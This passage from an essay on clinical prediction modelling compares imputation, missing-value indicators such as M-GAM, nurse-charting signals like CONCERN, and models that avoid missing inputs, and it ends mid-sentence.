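The main argument for imputation is that a model should describe patients' physiology rather than hospitals' testing decisions. A doctor wants to know what a lactate of 5 means for a patient. The answer depends mostly on physiology, which is much the same everywhere, whereas the decision to order the test depends on local protocols, staffing and prices. After imputation, every patient has a lactate value, and the data no longer show who was tested. Unless the imputed values are recognizable, as they were at a P/F ratio of 323.6, the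 model can only relate the outcome to the patient's condition. By contrast, Sisk and colleagues warn that a model with missingness among its inputs may not transfer to a hospital with different measurement protocols.

Imputation also keeps every patient in the analysis. Complete-case analysis, the simplest alternative, drops anyone with a missing value, which can exclude many patients even when each input is mostly complete. *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 3,532 breast cancer patients with eleven inputs. Only two of the inputs were missing for more than 15% of patients, but 22% of patients lacked at least one. In ordinary hospital records the loss would be much larger, and the remaining patients would tend to be sicker.

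Finally, imputation has a sound theory when values are missing at random (MAR). Under MAR, untested patients have the same distribution of values as tested patients whose other recorded values match theirs. An analyst can therefore learn that distribution from the tested patients and average the risk over it:

$$P(Y=1 \mid X_{obs}) = \int P(Y=1 \mid X_{obs}, x_{mis})\, P(x_{mis} \mid X_{obs})\, dx_{mis}$$

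The first factor inside the integral is the risk model for patients with complete data. The second is the imputation model.

### Chained equations

The usual way to do multiple imputation is multivariate imputation by chained equations (MICE), which Austin, White and colleagues (2021) describe in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*. Suppose every patient has a recorded age and outcome, but some lack a cholesterol result, a blood pressure reading or both.

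1. Fill each blank temporarily with a value drawn at random from the recorded values of the same measurement.
2. Using only the patients with a recorded cholesterol, fit a regression that predicts cholesterol from age, blood pressure and the outcome.
3. Shift the regression's coefficients by random amounts, to reflect how uncertain the data leave them.
4. For each patient without a cholesterol result, use the shifted regression to work out the distribution of plausible values, and draw one.
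5. Do the same for blood pressure, using the new cholesterol values.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, typically 5 to 20 times. The last values drawn complete one dataset.
7. Start again from step 1 to make the next dataset.

The analyst fits the risk model to each completed dataset and averages the coefficients. Early advice was to make three to five datasets, but faster computers have made 20 to 100 common.

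The random draws matter because filling each gap with a single best guess understates how much the data vary. Replacing every missing blood pressure with the average reduces the spread of blood pressure and weakens its link with age. If regression estimates are used instead, the filled-in points all lie exactly on the regression line, so the link looks too strong. Regression can also produce impossible values, such as a negative count. To avoid this, analysts often use predictive mean matching, which finds perhaps ten patients with similar predicted values and copies the recorded value of one of them at random.

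### The outcome is unknown at the bedside

Random draws used to fill in a missing input need to take the outcome into account, even though this looks like cheating, because draws that ignore it weaken the estimated relationship between the two. Suppose the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of a test result, and half the results are missing completely at random. If the analyst fills the gaps with random draws that ignore the outcome, half the patients have a result unrelated to their outcome, and a line fitted to all the patients has a slope of 0.5 instead of 1.

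Deterministic imputation, which fills each gap with one fixed estimate, has the opposite requirement. If the analyst gives every untested patient in this example the average result, those patients don't affect the slope, which stays at 1. If the estimates used the outcome, they would follow it too closely and the slope would be above 1. *The `Why' behind including `Y' in your imputation model* (2023) derives the general rule that imputation must use the outcome when drawing random values but must leave it out when filling in fixed estimates. The developers of QRISK, a British model of cardiovascular risk, at first drew random values without using the outcome, and readers pointed out the mistake in published responses.

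When a doctor uses the model, the outcome hasn't happened yet. One solution is to add the new patient to the training data with a blank outcome and rerun the whole procedure, which imputes the outcome along with the missing inputs. The model then uses those inputs to predict the outcome. As Mi and colleagues point out, this takes time and requires secure storage of the original patients' data wherever doctors use the model. They prefer deterministic imputation, which needs only a fixed equation for each input that might be missing.

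When developers choose how to handle missing values in training, they also need to plan for missing values in clinical use. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, simulated 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 patients to develop a model and another 100,000 to test it. If doctors must supply every input, the results favour multiple imputation that includes the outcome. If doctors may leave inputs blank, developers should use the same imputation method in development, testing and use. Otherwise calibration generally suffers, or testing misrepresents how the model will perform. When missingness depended on both the missing value and the outcome, none of the imputation methods produced a well-calibrated model for patients with complete data.

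### Which risk to estimate

The strongest recent evidence for multiple imputation comes from *On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels* (Mertens, 2026). Mertens simulated patients so that each one's true risk was known. Each patient had three inputs, two of which could be missing. Mertens compared multiple imputation with missing indicators (extra inputs that mark missing values) and with pattern submodels (a separate model for each combination of missing inputs).

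In the main scenarios, the chance that a value was missing depended on the outcome. Statisticians count this as MAR in the training data because the outcome is recorded there, although the definition given earlier excludes it. With 1,000 training patients and the higher level of missingness, the 95% intervals from multiple imputation contained the true risk about 95% of the time, while those from the other two methods almost never did.

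But those two methods had much better AUCs and better Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome. Mertens considers these scores inflated, because the methods pushed predictions towards 0 and 1, beyond the true risks. That conclusion depends on the simulation's definition of true risk as the risk given the patient's test values, ignoring whether anyone measured them. A blank was evidence about the outcome, and it meant the same thing in the test data, so the predictions that used it were closer to what happened. The experiment therefore shows that imputation can recover the risk implied by a patient's condition, which is what its defenders want, but not that it predicts outcomes better. When missingness did not depend on the outcome, the AUCs and Brier scores were almost identical.

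Mertens also found a practical advantage to filling in missing values. With 200 training patients and 10% missingness, the software failed to fit the indicator model properly in more than 900 of 1,000 simulated datasets, and failed to fit the full set of submodels properly in nearly all 1,000, because some combinations of missing values had too few patients or too few outcomes. The simulation used a deliberately strong link between missingness and outcome, which made these failures more likely, but small clinical datasets often have rare combinations too.

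### Assuming that the result would have been normal

Many clinical scores use a much simpler method, normal-value imputation. Intensive-care severity scores such as APACHE and SOFA add points for abnormal measurements, and people who calculate them commonly give a missing measurement no points, which treats it as normal. Tsvetanova and colleagues mention a similar method for yes/no inputs, the "risk factor absent" approach, which fills in the most common category.

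The method assumes, often reasonably, that doctors test nearly everyone whose result would be abnormal. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lactate that nobody measured because the clinician expected it to be normal. Chained equations would go wrong here because they are fitted only to tested patients, which is also why the estimated P/F ratios went wrong.

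Normal-value imputation is also easy to read. A doctor can see that the score counted lactate as normal and can disagree. But it fails when a test is missing for some other reason. If the lactate analyser breaks down for a night, every patient in shock that night scores as though their lactate were normal. As with the stress index, less-tested patients tend to look healthier than they are. A hospital that orders fewer tests than other hospitals therefore appears to have healthier patients, so its death rate looks worse than it should.

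### Why almost any imputation can work for a flexible model

A theorem seems to make the choice of method unimportant. Let $\Phi$ be the rule that fills in the blanks and $g$ the model fitted afterwards. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, proved that for almost every smooth rule $\Phi$, the best possible $g$ satisfies

$$g(\Phi(X_{obs}, M)) = E[Y \mid X_{obs}, M]$$

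The right side is the best possible prediction from the recorded values and the mask. For a yes/no outcome, it is the patient's risk. The result holds for every missingness mechanism, even when the filled-in values are far from the truth.

With two inputs, each patient can be plotted as a point, with $X_1$ across and $X_2$ up. Patients with both values are scattered over the plane. Patients missing $X_2$ all lie on one curve, because the imputation rule computes their $X_2$ from their $X_1$. A curve has no area, so practically no patient with complete data falls exactly on it. A flexible enough model can therefore make one prediction on the curve and a different one right beside it.

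*Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) states that predictions made after imputation are optimal only if the model can still distinguish filled-in values from recorded ones. The published version adds that filling in the mean can be optimal, while filling in the most common category is not. If "non-smoker" replaces every unknown smoking status, for example, no model can separate those patients from real non-smokers. This theorem is awkward support for imputation, because the optimal predictions depend on detecting who went untested, and that is the information defenders of imputation wanted to keep out. Perfect imputation would remove that information and can make predictions worse.

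The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can learn any function, so it provides little assurance for simple models. With $d$ inputs there are $2^d$ possible masks, and each may need its own formula. For example, when $X_3$ is missing, a related input $X_1$ should usually count for more. A linear model has only one weight for $X_1$, and a GAM has only one curve. A GAM can give the filled-in value of $X_3$ its own score, as the P/F curve did at the mean, but it can't change the curve for $X_1$ when $X_3$ is missing.

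If the outcome is a linear function of the inputs, the original linear model remains optimal when each blank receives the average value expected from the recorded data and the mask. But most clinical models predict a probability, which is not linear in the score. Suppose a missing test result would put a patient's log-odds at either −4 or 0, with equal chance. The corresponding risks are 1.8% and 50%, so the patient's risk is their average, 26%. Filling in the average test result gives log-odds of −2 and a risk of 12%. Multiple imputation avoids this error if the software averages the predicted risks rather than the inputs.

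### The printed weights and the weights in force

Even an accurate imputation can make a readable model misleading. Suppose a hospital publishes the score

$$X_1 + X_2 + 0.5X_3$$

and its software fills in a missing $X_3$ as $X_1 + 2X_2$. For a patient without $X_3$, the score is

$$X_1 + X_2 + 0.5(X_1 + 2X_2) = 1.5X_1 + 2X_2$$

The printed score gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ a weight of 1 each, but their effective weights are 1.5 and 2. The new weights may well be right, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ now also substitute for $X_3$. But a doctor who reads the printed score will think $X_2$ matters half as much as it does for this patient.

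The problem is worse if the model uses a curved function of $X_3$. Suppose it adds $X_3^2$. After the same substitution, the added term becomes

$$(X_1 + 2X_2)^2 = X_1^2 + 4X_1X_2 + 4X_2^2$$

The middle term makes the effect of $X_1$ now depend on $X_2$, so two separate curves can't show it. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* illustrates this point with the same imputation rule. A reader could still view the result as a surface when two inputs remain, but nobody could draw it if the imputation rule used five inputs.

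Multiple imputation adds a further difficulty for models that select their own inputs or rules. In *Interpretable Prediction Rule Ensembles in the Presence of Missing Data*, Schroeder, Schwerter and colleagues (2024) studied models made of short if-then rules. Five imputed datasets can produce five different sets of rules that can't be sensibly averaged, so the researchers stacked the datasets into one before fitting the model. In simulations with 200 or 400 cases, the imputation methods that recovered the most true rules also led the model to select more false ones. Rounding the inputs shortened the rule lists with little loss of accuracy, as long as the rounding wasn't too coarse.

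Defenders can reply that the hospital should publish the imputation model next to the risk model, so that nothing is hidden. This is a good answer for a linear score with a few linear imputation equations. The hospital could do the algebra in advance and print one row of weights for each combination of missing inputs. Sixteen rows would be enough for the ten measurements that Weavil and colleagues extracted.

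The reply is much weaker for the methods that statisticians recommend. A set of chained equations with random draws has no single row of weights for a patient, and an imputation model made of random forests is no more readable than a black-box risk model. Developers often can't easily share the imputation model either. Digitale and colleagues note that most imputation packages do not let users save a fitted model and apply it to new patients.

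Publishing the imputation model also doesn't make it correct. Its equations come from patients whom doctors chose to test, so the claim that imputation keeps local testing habits out of the model depends on the MAR assumption. If MAR fails, those habits affect the predictions through the filled-in values.

### Whether better imputation improves predictions

Digitale and colleagues ran a comparison on the records of 886 children on breathing tubes in a San Francisco intensive care unit, divided into 50,187 four-hour windows. About 18% of the values were missing. They first filled every gap, then deleted values under five mechanisms: MCAR, MAR and three strengths of MNAR. Under each mechanism, they deleted a share of values that was about half the original missing share, equal to it or twice it. They repeated each combination 20 times, which produced 300 datasets for each of two outcomes: whether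 staff would successfully remove the tube, and the child's next blood pressure.

The table shows how much closer each method came to the deleted values than mean imputation did on the tube removal datasets. Closeness is measured by mean squared error, after scaling every measurement to a standard deviation of 1.

| Method | Average reduction in error | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Last observation carried forward | 0.41 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
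| Random forests | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.43 |
| LASSO regression | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Bayesian regression with predictive mean matching | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.34 |

The best-performing method, last observation carried forward, reuses the patient's previous value. It also generally gave the best predictions, but its average advantage over other imputation methods was only 1.28% (range −0.07% to 7.2%). The amount of missing data affected performance more than the mechanism behind the missingness did.

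Mean imputation recovered the deleted values least accurately, yet boosted trees classified tube removal almost as well with it as with the best method. Boosted trees can detect a repeated constant. Mean imputation did comparatively worse with LASSO regression, a linear model that drops weak inputs and is the closest thing in the study to a readable score. This fits the theorem, which guarantees good predictions from crude imputation only for flexible models.

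The study's design somewhat favoured carrying values forward, because the complete dataset was partly filled in by interpolating between a child's readings and copying the nearest one. Carrying forward still performed best when Digitale and colleagues counted only values that had been real measurements. But the result may not apply to family practice. Intensive care staff measure patients every few hours, while a family doctor's last cholesterol result may be three years old, and a new patient has no previous value. The study also left out missing indicators, because changes in practice can make them unreliable, so it doesn't show whether imputation works better than they do. Still, a carried-forward value has a clear advantage for a doctor, because it is a real measurement of the same patient and the software can show its date.

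More accurate imputation also improves predictions only a little in broader comparisons. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, tested four imputation methods with three prediction models on 19 datasets, deleting 20% or 50% of values completely at random. Raising the $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of the imputed values by 0.1 typically raised the $R^2$ of the predictions by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, switching from the worst imputation method to the best would raise the $R^2$ of the predictions by about 0.0075. When the chance of a missing value depended on the value itself, better imputation slightly harmed XGBoost's predictions on average unless the model also had indicators showing which values were missing.

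*When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026) ranked imputation methods in two ways, by how well they recovered missing numbers and by how well a classifier then performed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.16 in one set of experiments and 0.32 in another, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A random-forest method came second at recovering numbers, but mean imputation often led to better classification. *Predicting missing values* (2026) concludes that imputation methods should not be judged only by how well they recreate the true data.

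In Le Morvan and Varoquaux's experiments, better imputation helped most clearly with the least flexible model, a basic neural network, and more reliably when the outcome was a linear function of the inputs. They didn't test a GAM or a points score, but the trend suggests that such models would gain more from good imputation than boosted trees do. These models also have the most readability to lose, because if a random forest fills in the missing inputs to a ten-line score, the reader has to understand the forest as well as the score.

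## The case for treating absence as information

When a doctor decides against a lactate test, the missing result may be the only evidence in the data of what the doctor saw in the patient. Some model builders therefore include whether a result is missing as an input.

Suppose 1,000 emergency patients have the same age and the same normal vital signs. Doctors order a lactate test for 200 of them, and 20 of those patients die. Of the other 800, 8 die. A model that ignores the orders can only predict the average risk, 2.8%, for everyone. But the risk is 1% for patients without an order and 10% for patients with one, even before the result comes back.

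In general, adding the mask to the inputs can't make the best possible prediction worse. Measured by squared error, the improvement is

$$E\big[(Y - E[Y \mid X_{obs}])^2\big] - E\big[(Y - E[Y \mid X_{obs}, M])^2\big] = E\big[(E[Y \mid X_{obs}, M] - E[Y \mid X_{obs}])^2\big]$$

The right side is the average squared difference between the predictions with and without the mask. It is zero only if the mask never changes the prediction. In the example, the mask lowers the average squared error by about 5%, from 0.0272 to 0.0259. That looks small given that the mask divides most patients' predicted risk by nearly three, so an overall score can understate how much the mask affects individual predictions. The result assumes unlimited data and the same testing habits in training and in use.

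### Why a blank can be worth more than the true value

A blank in a record can be more useful to a model than the true value would be. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, by Hayden McTavish, Jon Donnelly, Margo Seltzer and Cynthia Rudin, proves this by constructing a case in which filling in every blank with the correct value makes predictions worse.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The outcome $Y$ equals $X_1 X_2$, except that it flips to the opposite value with probability $k_1$. $X_2$ is always present, but $X_1$ may be missing. Its mask $M$ equals $Y$, except that it flips with probability $k_2$.

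Take $k_1 = 0.2$, $k_2 = 0.1$ and 1,000 patients. The product $X_1 X_2$ is 1 for 250 of them. The outcome occurs in 200 of those 250, and in 150 of the other 750. A model given the true $X_1$ and $X_2$ can do no better than predict their product, which is wrong for 50 patients in the first group and 150 in the second, so its accuracy is at most 80%.

The mask divides the same patients as follows.

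| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ missing | 315 | 65 |
| $X_1$ recorded | 35 | 585 |

A model that predicts the outcome whenever $X_1$ is missing is right for 315 + 585 = 900 patients, or 90%. A model with the mask can also use $X_2$ and recorded values of $X_1$, but with these numbers the extra values never change the better guess, so its accuracy is still 90%. The mask gives higher accuracy than the true value whenever $k_2$ is smaller than $k_1$.

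The mask predicts the outcome better than perfect imputation does because it reflects the random flips that made the outcome differ from $X_1 X_2$, which knowing $X_1$ cannot reveal. In a clinic, the equivalent is a doctor knowing something about the patient that isn't in the inputs. Perfect imputation erases that information because it makes filled-in values indistinguishable from recorded ones. An analyst who fills in the true values but keeps the mask as a separate input loses no information.

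The mask in this example is unrealistically informative, since no doctor's test orders match the outcome 90% of the time. McTavish and colleagues anticipate this complaint and give a second construction with a much noisier mask. Only a quarter of the $X_1$ values are missing. The mask is unrelated to the outcome for half of the patients and wrong a quarter of the time for the rest. A third input matches the outcome in 10 patients out of 11. Perfect imputation now gives an accuracy of 91.7%, while a simple rule that uses the mask instead reaches 92.2%, half a percentage point higher. The proof shows that even perfect imputation can lose information, but it doesn't establish how much is lost in practice.

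### Tests ordered for patients who deteriorate

Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, measured this using 105,198 inpatient encounters from 2014 to 2016 on the general wards of Duke University Hospital, where doctors order tests selectively. Nurse managers there consult a risk score at 8 am and 8 pm, so the researchers divided each stay into 12-hour blocks and predicted whether the patient would die on the ward or move to intensive care in the next block. Within a week, 4.7% of the patients had one of these outcomes.

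The models used twelve laboratory tests. Five were routine, such as sodium, and patients who deteriorated had these about 25% more often than other patients. Doctors ordered the other seven only when they saw a reason to, and the gap for those was much wider. The table gives the share of patients who had the test at least once.

| Test | Did not deteriorate | Deteriorated |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial oxygen pressure | 15.8% | 70.8% |
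| Arterial pH | 11.8% | 52.9% |
| Lactate | 14.5% | 40.0% |
| Troponin (heart damage) | 10.4% | 19.1% |

These shares overstate how well a test order predicts trouble, because some of the tests may date from hours when the patient was already visibly getting worse. An order also partly predicts another clinical decision, since a doctor worried enough to order an arterial blood test is more likely to send the patient to intensive care.

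Sun and colleagues then compared five ways of handling missing values in three kinds of model: a logistic regression that drops weak inputs, a basic neural network, and a recurrent neural network that processes each patient's data over time. Two of the methods give absence its own representation. Categorical encoding labels each test as unknown, low, normal or high. A missingness embedding represents "missing" as a short list of numbers that a neural network learns during training. The other three methods fill in the average, a normal value, or a random draw from chained equations.

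Chained equations gave the lowest AUC in all three kinds of model. In the recurrent network, which had the best AUC overall, categorical encoding and embeddings did best. In the two simpler models, the best method was to carry forward the patient's last result and assume a normal value if there was none. That method treats a test that hasn't been ordered as a sign of health, even though it has no explicit input for absence.

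The comparison is weaker evidence against imputation than it looks. The chained equations apparently left out the outcome, so some of their poor performance may come from that mistake rather than from discarding the missingness mask. The study also reports only AUCs, which don't measure calibration.

The gain is smaller where doctors' choices matter less. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2026) compared methods for predicting bloodstream infections caused by central lines, tubes placed in large veins. According to the abstract, as reproduced on the website IVTeam, methods with missing indicators ranked first, but the choice of imputation method barely affected performance.

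### Indicators and separate models

Categorical encoding is easy to read, since a doctor can look up the points for "unknown" just as for "high", but it discards the exact result. A missing indicator keeps the exact result and adds a second input, $m$, which is 1 when the result is missing and 0 otherwise. In a logistic regression, lactate then contributes

$$\beta x + \gamma m$$

to the log-odds. The software still needs some number $c$ in place of a missing $x$, so a patient without a result gets $\beta c + \gamma$. Training can choose $\gamma$ to suit any $c$, so the choice of $c$ doesn't affect the predictions, but it does affect the printed weight.

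Suppose $\beta$ is 0.4 and a missing lactate should add 0.2 in total. If the software fills blanks with 0, $\gamma$ is 0.2. If it fills them with the average lactate of 3, $\gamma$ is −1.0, because 0.4 × 3 − 1.0 = 0.2. The two models make identical predictions, but a reader might conclude from the first that a missing lactate raises the risk and from the second that it lowers it. Readers need to know the filler to interpret $\gamma$, because $\gamma$ is the difference in score between an untested patient and an otherwise identical patient whose measured lactate equals the filler.

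An indicator also only moves the score up or down. It can't give blood pressure more weight when lactate is missing, although blood pressure may then have to substitute for lactate. Pattern submodels can change the weights because the developer trains a separate model for each mask, using only the patients with that mask and the variables recorded for all of them. For instance, one logistic regression might use age, blood pressure and lactate, while another uses age and blood pressure for patients without a lactate result. Each model is as readable as an ordinary regression, uses no invented values, and can fit whatever relationship holds among its patients.

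Fitting a separate model for each mask, or pattern of missing inputs, is difficult because there can be so many masks. With 49 inputs, the number that McTavish and colleagues used from an intensive-care database of 30,238 patients, more than 560 trillion masks are possible. Most never occur, but each one that does leaves fewer patients for fitting the other models, and a patient with a new mask has no model. In Mertens's simulation, the software often failed to fit all the submodels even though only two inputs could be missing.

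A compromise is a single model in which each missing value can change the weights of the other inputs. With $d$ inputs, this requires $d$ ordinary weights, $d$ indicators and $d(d-1)$ terms that combine an indicator with another input. The total is 110 weights for ten inputs and 2,450 for 49. That is far fewer than the number of submodels, but still too many to read.

### M-GAM

M-GAM, short for missingness-GAM, is McTavish and colleagues' version of this compromise. Its score is

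$$\beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j,r} \gamma_{j,r}\, \mathbf{1}\{x_j \text{ missing for reason } r\} + \sum_{j,\, j',\, r,\, k} \alpha_{j,j',r,k}\, \mathbf{1}\{x_j \text{ missing for reason } r \text{ and } x_{j'} \le t_{j',k}\}$$

The first sum is an ordinary GAM with step-shaped curves, except that a feature's curve contributes nothing when its value is missing. The second sum contains the missing indicators. The third contains the adjustment terms, which change the curve for $x_{j'}$ when $x_j$ is missing. The curve for $x_{j'}$ can step up or down at the thresholds $t_{j',k}$.

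Suppose an M-GAM adds 0.8 to the score of patients over 75. If a patient's lactate result is missing, the model subtracts 0.5, then adds a further 0.3 if the patient is over 75. An 80-year-old without a lactate result gets 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.6 from these terms, and a 50-year-old without one gets −0.5. A doctor can see this as two curves for age, one for patients with a lactate result and one for those without.

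Treating absence as information avoids the hidden changes that imputation made to the weights in the hospital's published score, $X_1 + X_2 + 0.5X_3$. An M-GAM could approximate the same changes with adjustment terms that would be visible in the printed model. For a missing yes/no input, McTavish and colleagues prove that an M-GAM can exactly match a GAM that averages its score over the imputed values, if the imputed probability is a suitable sum of functions of the other inputs.

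An M-GAM has limits that separate submodels don't. If lactate and blood pressure are both missing, it adds the terms for each but has no term for both being missing together. It also can't model interactions between two recorded inputs, so it can't reproduce the $4X_1X_2$ term that appeared when the hospital's score used a curve for $X_3$.

The index $r$ in the formula allows a separate weight for each reason why a value is missing. The paper's lending dataset, from the credit-scoring company FICO, has three codes for these reasons. The code −7 means no information of that type was available, −8 means there was no usable information, and −9 means there was no credit bureau report or nobody looked into it. A hospital could similarly distinguish a test that nobody ordered from a sample that the laboratory lost. Separate codes make the model easier to interpret, as the infant-death records showed,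 but McTavish and colleagues found no dramatic differences in accuracy when they tried separate codes, a single combined code and mixtures of both on the FICO data.

All these terms add up quickly. With 23 inputs, as in the FICO data, and eight thresholds for each, an ordinary GAM has 185 coefficients. An M-GAM with a single missingness code has 4,256, and three codes raise that to 12,398. To keep the model readable, training minimises

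$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-y_i\, g(x_i)} + \lambda_0 \times (\text{number of non-zero coefficients})$$

where $g(x_i)$ is the score for person $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the outcome occurred and −1 if not. The first part is small when the scores have the right sign and are far from zero. The second charges a fixed price, $\lambda_0$, for every coefficient that isn't zero. In the best model, therefore, each remaining coefficient lowers the first part by at least $\lambda_0$. McTavish and colleagues chose the price by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the model on part of the training data and tests it on the rest.

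They also point out a flaw in penalizing every coefficient equally. Adjusting a curve already in the model is easier for a reader to follow than adding a new input, so it should probably carry a smaller penalty.

### What M-GAM achieved on real data

The main experiments used the FICO data on 10,459 borrowers, the intensive-care data, a dataset of 1,756 breast cancer patients and one of 676 patients with suspected throat infections. The appendix adds two small datasets on kidney and heart disease. McTavish and colleagues compared M-GAM with logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. They trained each comparison model on ten imputed copies of the data, with and without missing indicators, and combined the results.

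On the FICO data, an M-GAM with 20 non-zero coefficients predicted whether people would repay a line of credit more accurately than a range of much larger models. With fewer than 40 coefficients, M-GAM matched the accuracy of GAMs that used multiple imputation. No alternative substantially outperformed it on the real clinical datasets. It also trained at least ten times faster than any of the multiple imputation methods.

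These are good results for anyone who wants a short model, but they are weaker evidence that discarding absence makes predictions worse. If it generally did, M-GAM should have beaten the models that used imputation alone, but on the real data it roughly tied with them. It did clearly better only when McTavish and colleagues deleted further values with a probability that depended on the outcome, which added the kind of signal M-GAM can use. Doctors' decisions also produce such signals, as the Duke data suggest, but not in every dataset or to the same degree.

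The paper also measures readability by counting coefficients, without having anyone read the models. Twenty coefficients are surely easier to check than thousands, but a short model can still mislead a reader who mistakes a missingness indicator for a medical fact.

### Nurses' charting as a warning signal

The most impressive evidence that records of care can help patients comes from CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses), a system designed to predict deterioration from how nurses document their patients. A worried nurse checks a patient more often, sometimes before the vital signs change. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which describes the approach, notes that other staff rarely look at what nurses write in the record. The designers wanted an electronic version of the coloured note a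 nurse might once have put at the front of a paper chart.

In the trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) list the signals. They include how often nurses record vital signs and comment on them, how often they write notes and what the notes contain, whether they give as-needed drugs or withhold any drugs, and when they do each of these things. The team drew the signals from experts and earlier research, then tested how well they predicted deterioration.

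The team chose a logistic regression partly because clinicians in focus groups said they wanted to understand the score. The system shows each patient as green, yellow or red, and a doctor or nurse can click to see the factors behind the colour. In retrospective tests, it performed about as well as the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), a widely used points score based on vital signs, but detected deterioration 42 hours earlier.

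The year-long trial covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units in two US health systems. It randomized whole units because doctors and nurses who move between patients could apply what they learned from the scores to patients in the control group. Staff in the intervention units received about half an hour of training and saw the colours in their patient lists. Staff in the other units gave usual care without the colours.

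In units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in other units, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. Casey (2025), in *How AI Uses Nurses’ Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, reports a 35.6% lower risk of death, an 11.2% shorter stay and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that stays were shorter by more than half a day on average.

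However, the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care rose by 24.9%. The protocol had listed such transfers among the bad outcomes that the system should reduce, but Casey's article presents the increase as a sign that staff acted sooner. The fall in deaths makes that interpretation plausible, though it was made after the results were known.

The trial gives strong evidence that a hospital can turn patterns of care into a useful warning. It can't show how much of the benefit came from the signals, because the control units had no comparable new score, display or training. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and tries to isolate the signals in records from intensive care units at 208 US hospitals. It compares MEWS, a model of how often nurses recorded observations,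 and a model that combines the two. Each prediction used data from at least 12 hours before the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or left the hospital.

Of the patients flagged by MEWS, 12% deteriorated, compared with 19% for the model of nurses' observations and 26% for the combined model, which also found slightly more of the patients at risk. But MEWS used fixed points and a fixed threshold, while the other two were logistic regressions trained on the data. Some of the combined model's advantage over MEWS may therefore come from training rather than from the nurses' behaviour. Comparing the two trained models is fairer, and shows that vital signs add information to the observation counts.

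CONCERN's success also doesn't transfer easily to an indicator that a model picks up incidentally. CONCERN's designers had reason to think that each signal reflected a nurse's worry. An M-GAM includes an indicator for missing lactate because it lowers the training error, whether the result is missing because the doctor wasn't worried, an insurer refused to pay or the analyser was broken. CONCERN also passes information from nurses to colleagues who might not otherwise have it. When a doctor decides against a lactate test and a model lowers its estimate of the patient's risk because the result is missing, the estimate partly repeats the doctor's own opinion but can be mistaken for independent evidence.

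Even deliberately chosen signals depend on local charting habits. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, says that charting differs between hospitals, units and even nurses on the same unit. A nurse with several very sick patients may take all measurements on time but enter them hours later.

### A weight that is visible but not medical

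One objection to missing indicators is that their weights reflect which patients doctors choose to test, rather than medical effects. If a model subtracts 0.5 when lactate is missing, that doesn't mean cancelling the test would protect the patient. The weight may also be wrong once doctors change which patients they test.

Defenders can accept all of this and still argue that a model trained on clinical records is likely to pick up testing habits anyway, and that an indicator at least shows their effect separately. In the P/F ratio curve, the same information was hidden in a dip at 323.6, where it also lowered the predicted risk of seriously ill patients. McTavish and colleagues acknowledge that missingness is especially vulnerable to change in medicine, but argue that a readable model lets people monitor it and adjust. For example, a hospital could check every month how many patients lack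 a lactate result and whether their death rate still matches the model's predictions.

I find this reply convincing as an argument for indicators over hidden imputation, but removing them is harder than it suggests. One example is the logistic regression that fills in a lactate of 3 and gives the indicator a weight of −1.0. If someone deletes the indicator, the filled-in value still adds 1.2 to the score, so the model scores every untested patient as if their lactate were 3. The hospital has to decide what an untested patient should score instead, or retrain the model.

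After retraining, a model can recover the information in a banned missingness indicator from a related one. Cholesterol and triglyceride results, for instance, tend to be missing together. A model trained with a penalty for each coefficient will probably keep only one of the two indicators, because the second adds little. If the hospital bans the indicator for missing cholesterol and retrains the model, it can use the one for missing triglycerides and make almost the same predictions.

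## The case for models that avoid missing values

A third approach is to train a model that seldom needs values that are missing. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Prediction with Missing Values at Test Time* (Stempfle, 2025) describes a 67-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department weak and tired. Her heart rate is 110, her systolic blood pressure is 88 and her temperature is 38.3°C, but nobody has ordered a lactate test yet. A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could fill in an average lactate of 2.2 or follow a default rule learned in training. Either way, the prediction would depend partly on something other than her own measurements.

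If a patient has no lactate result, a model that avoids missing values would assess her from her vital signs instead of a guessed lactate level. The explanation would mention only facts in her record, such as low blood pressure, which a doctor can check. With imputation, the explanation would include a lactate level that nobody measured, and with a missing indicator, it would include the doctor's decision not to order the test. Stempfle adds that hospitals could avoid ordering a costly or invasive procedure, such as an MRI scan or a biopsy, just to fill in a missing value.

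### Missingness reliance

Stempfle and Johansson (2023), in *MINTY*, measured how often a model needs values that are missing. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, then built a general training method around that measure. For a model $h$ and a patient $x$, it is

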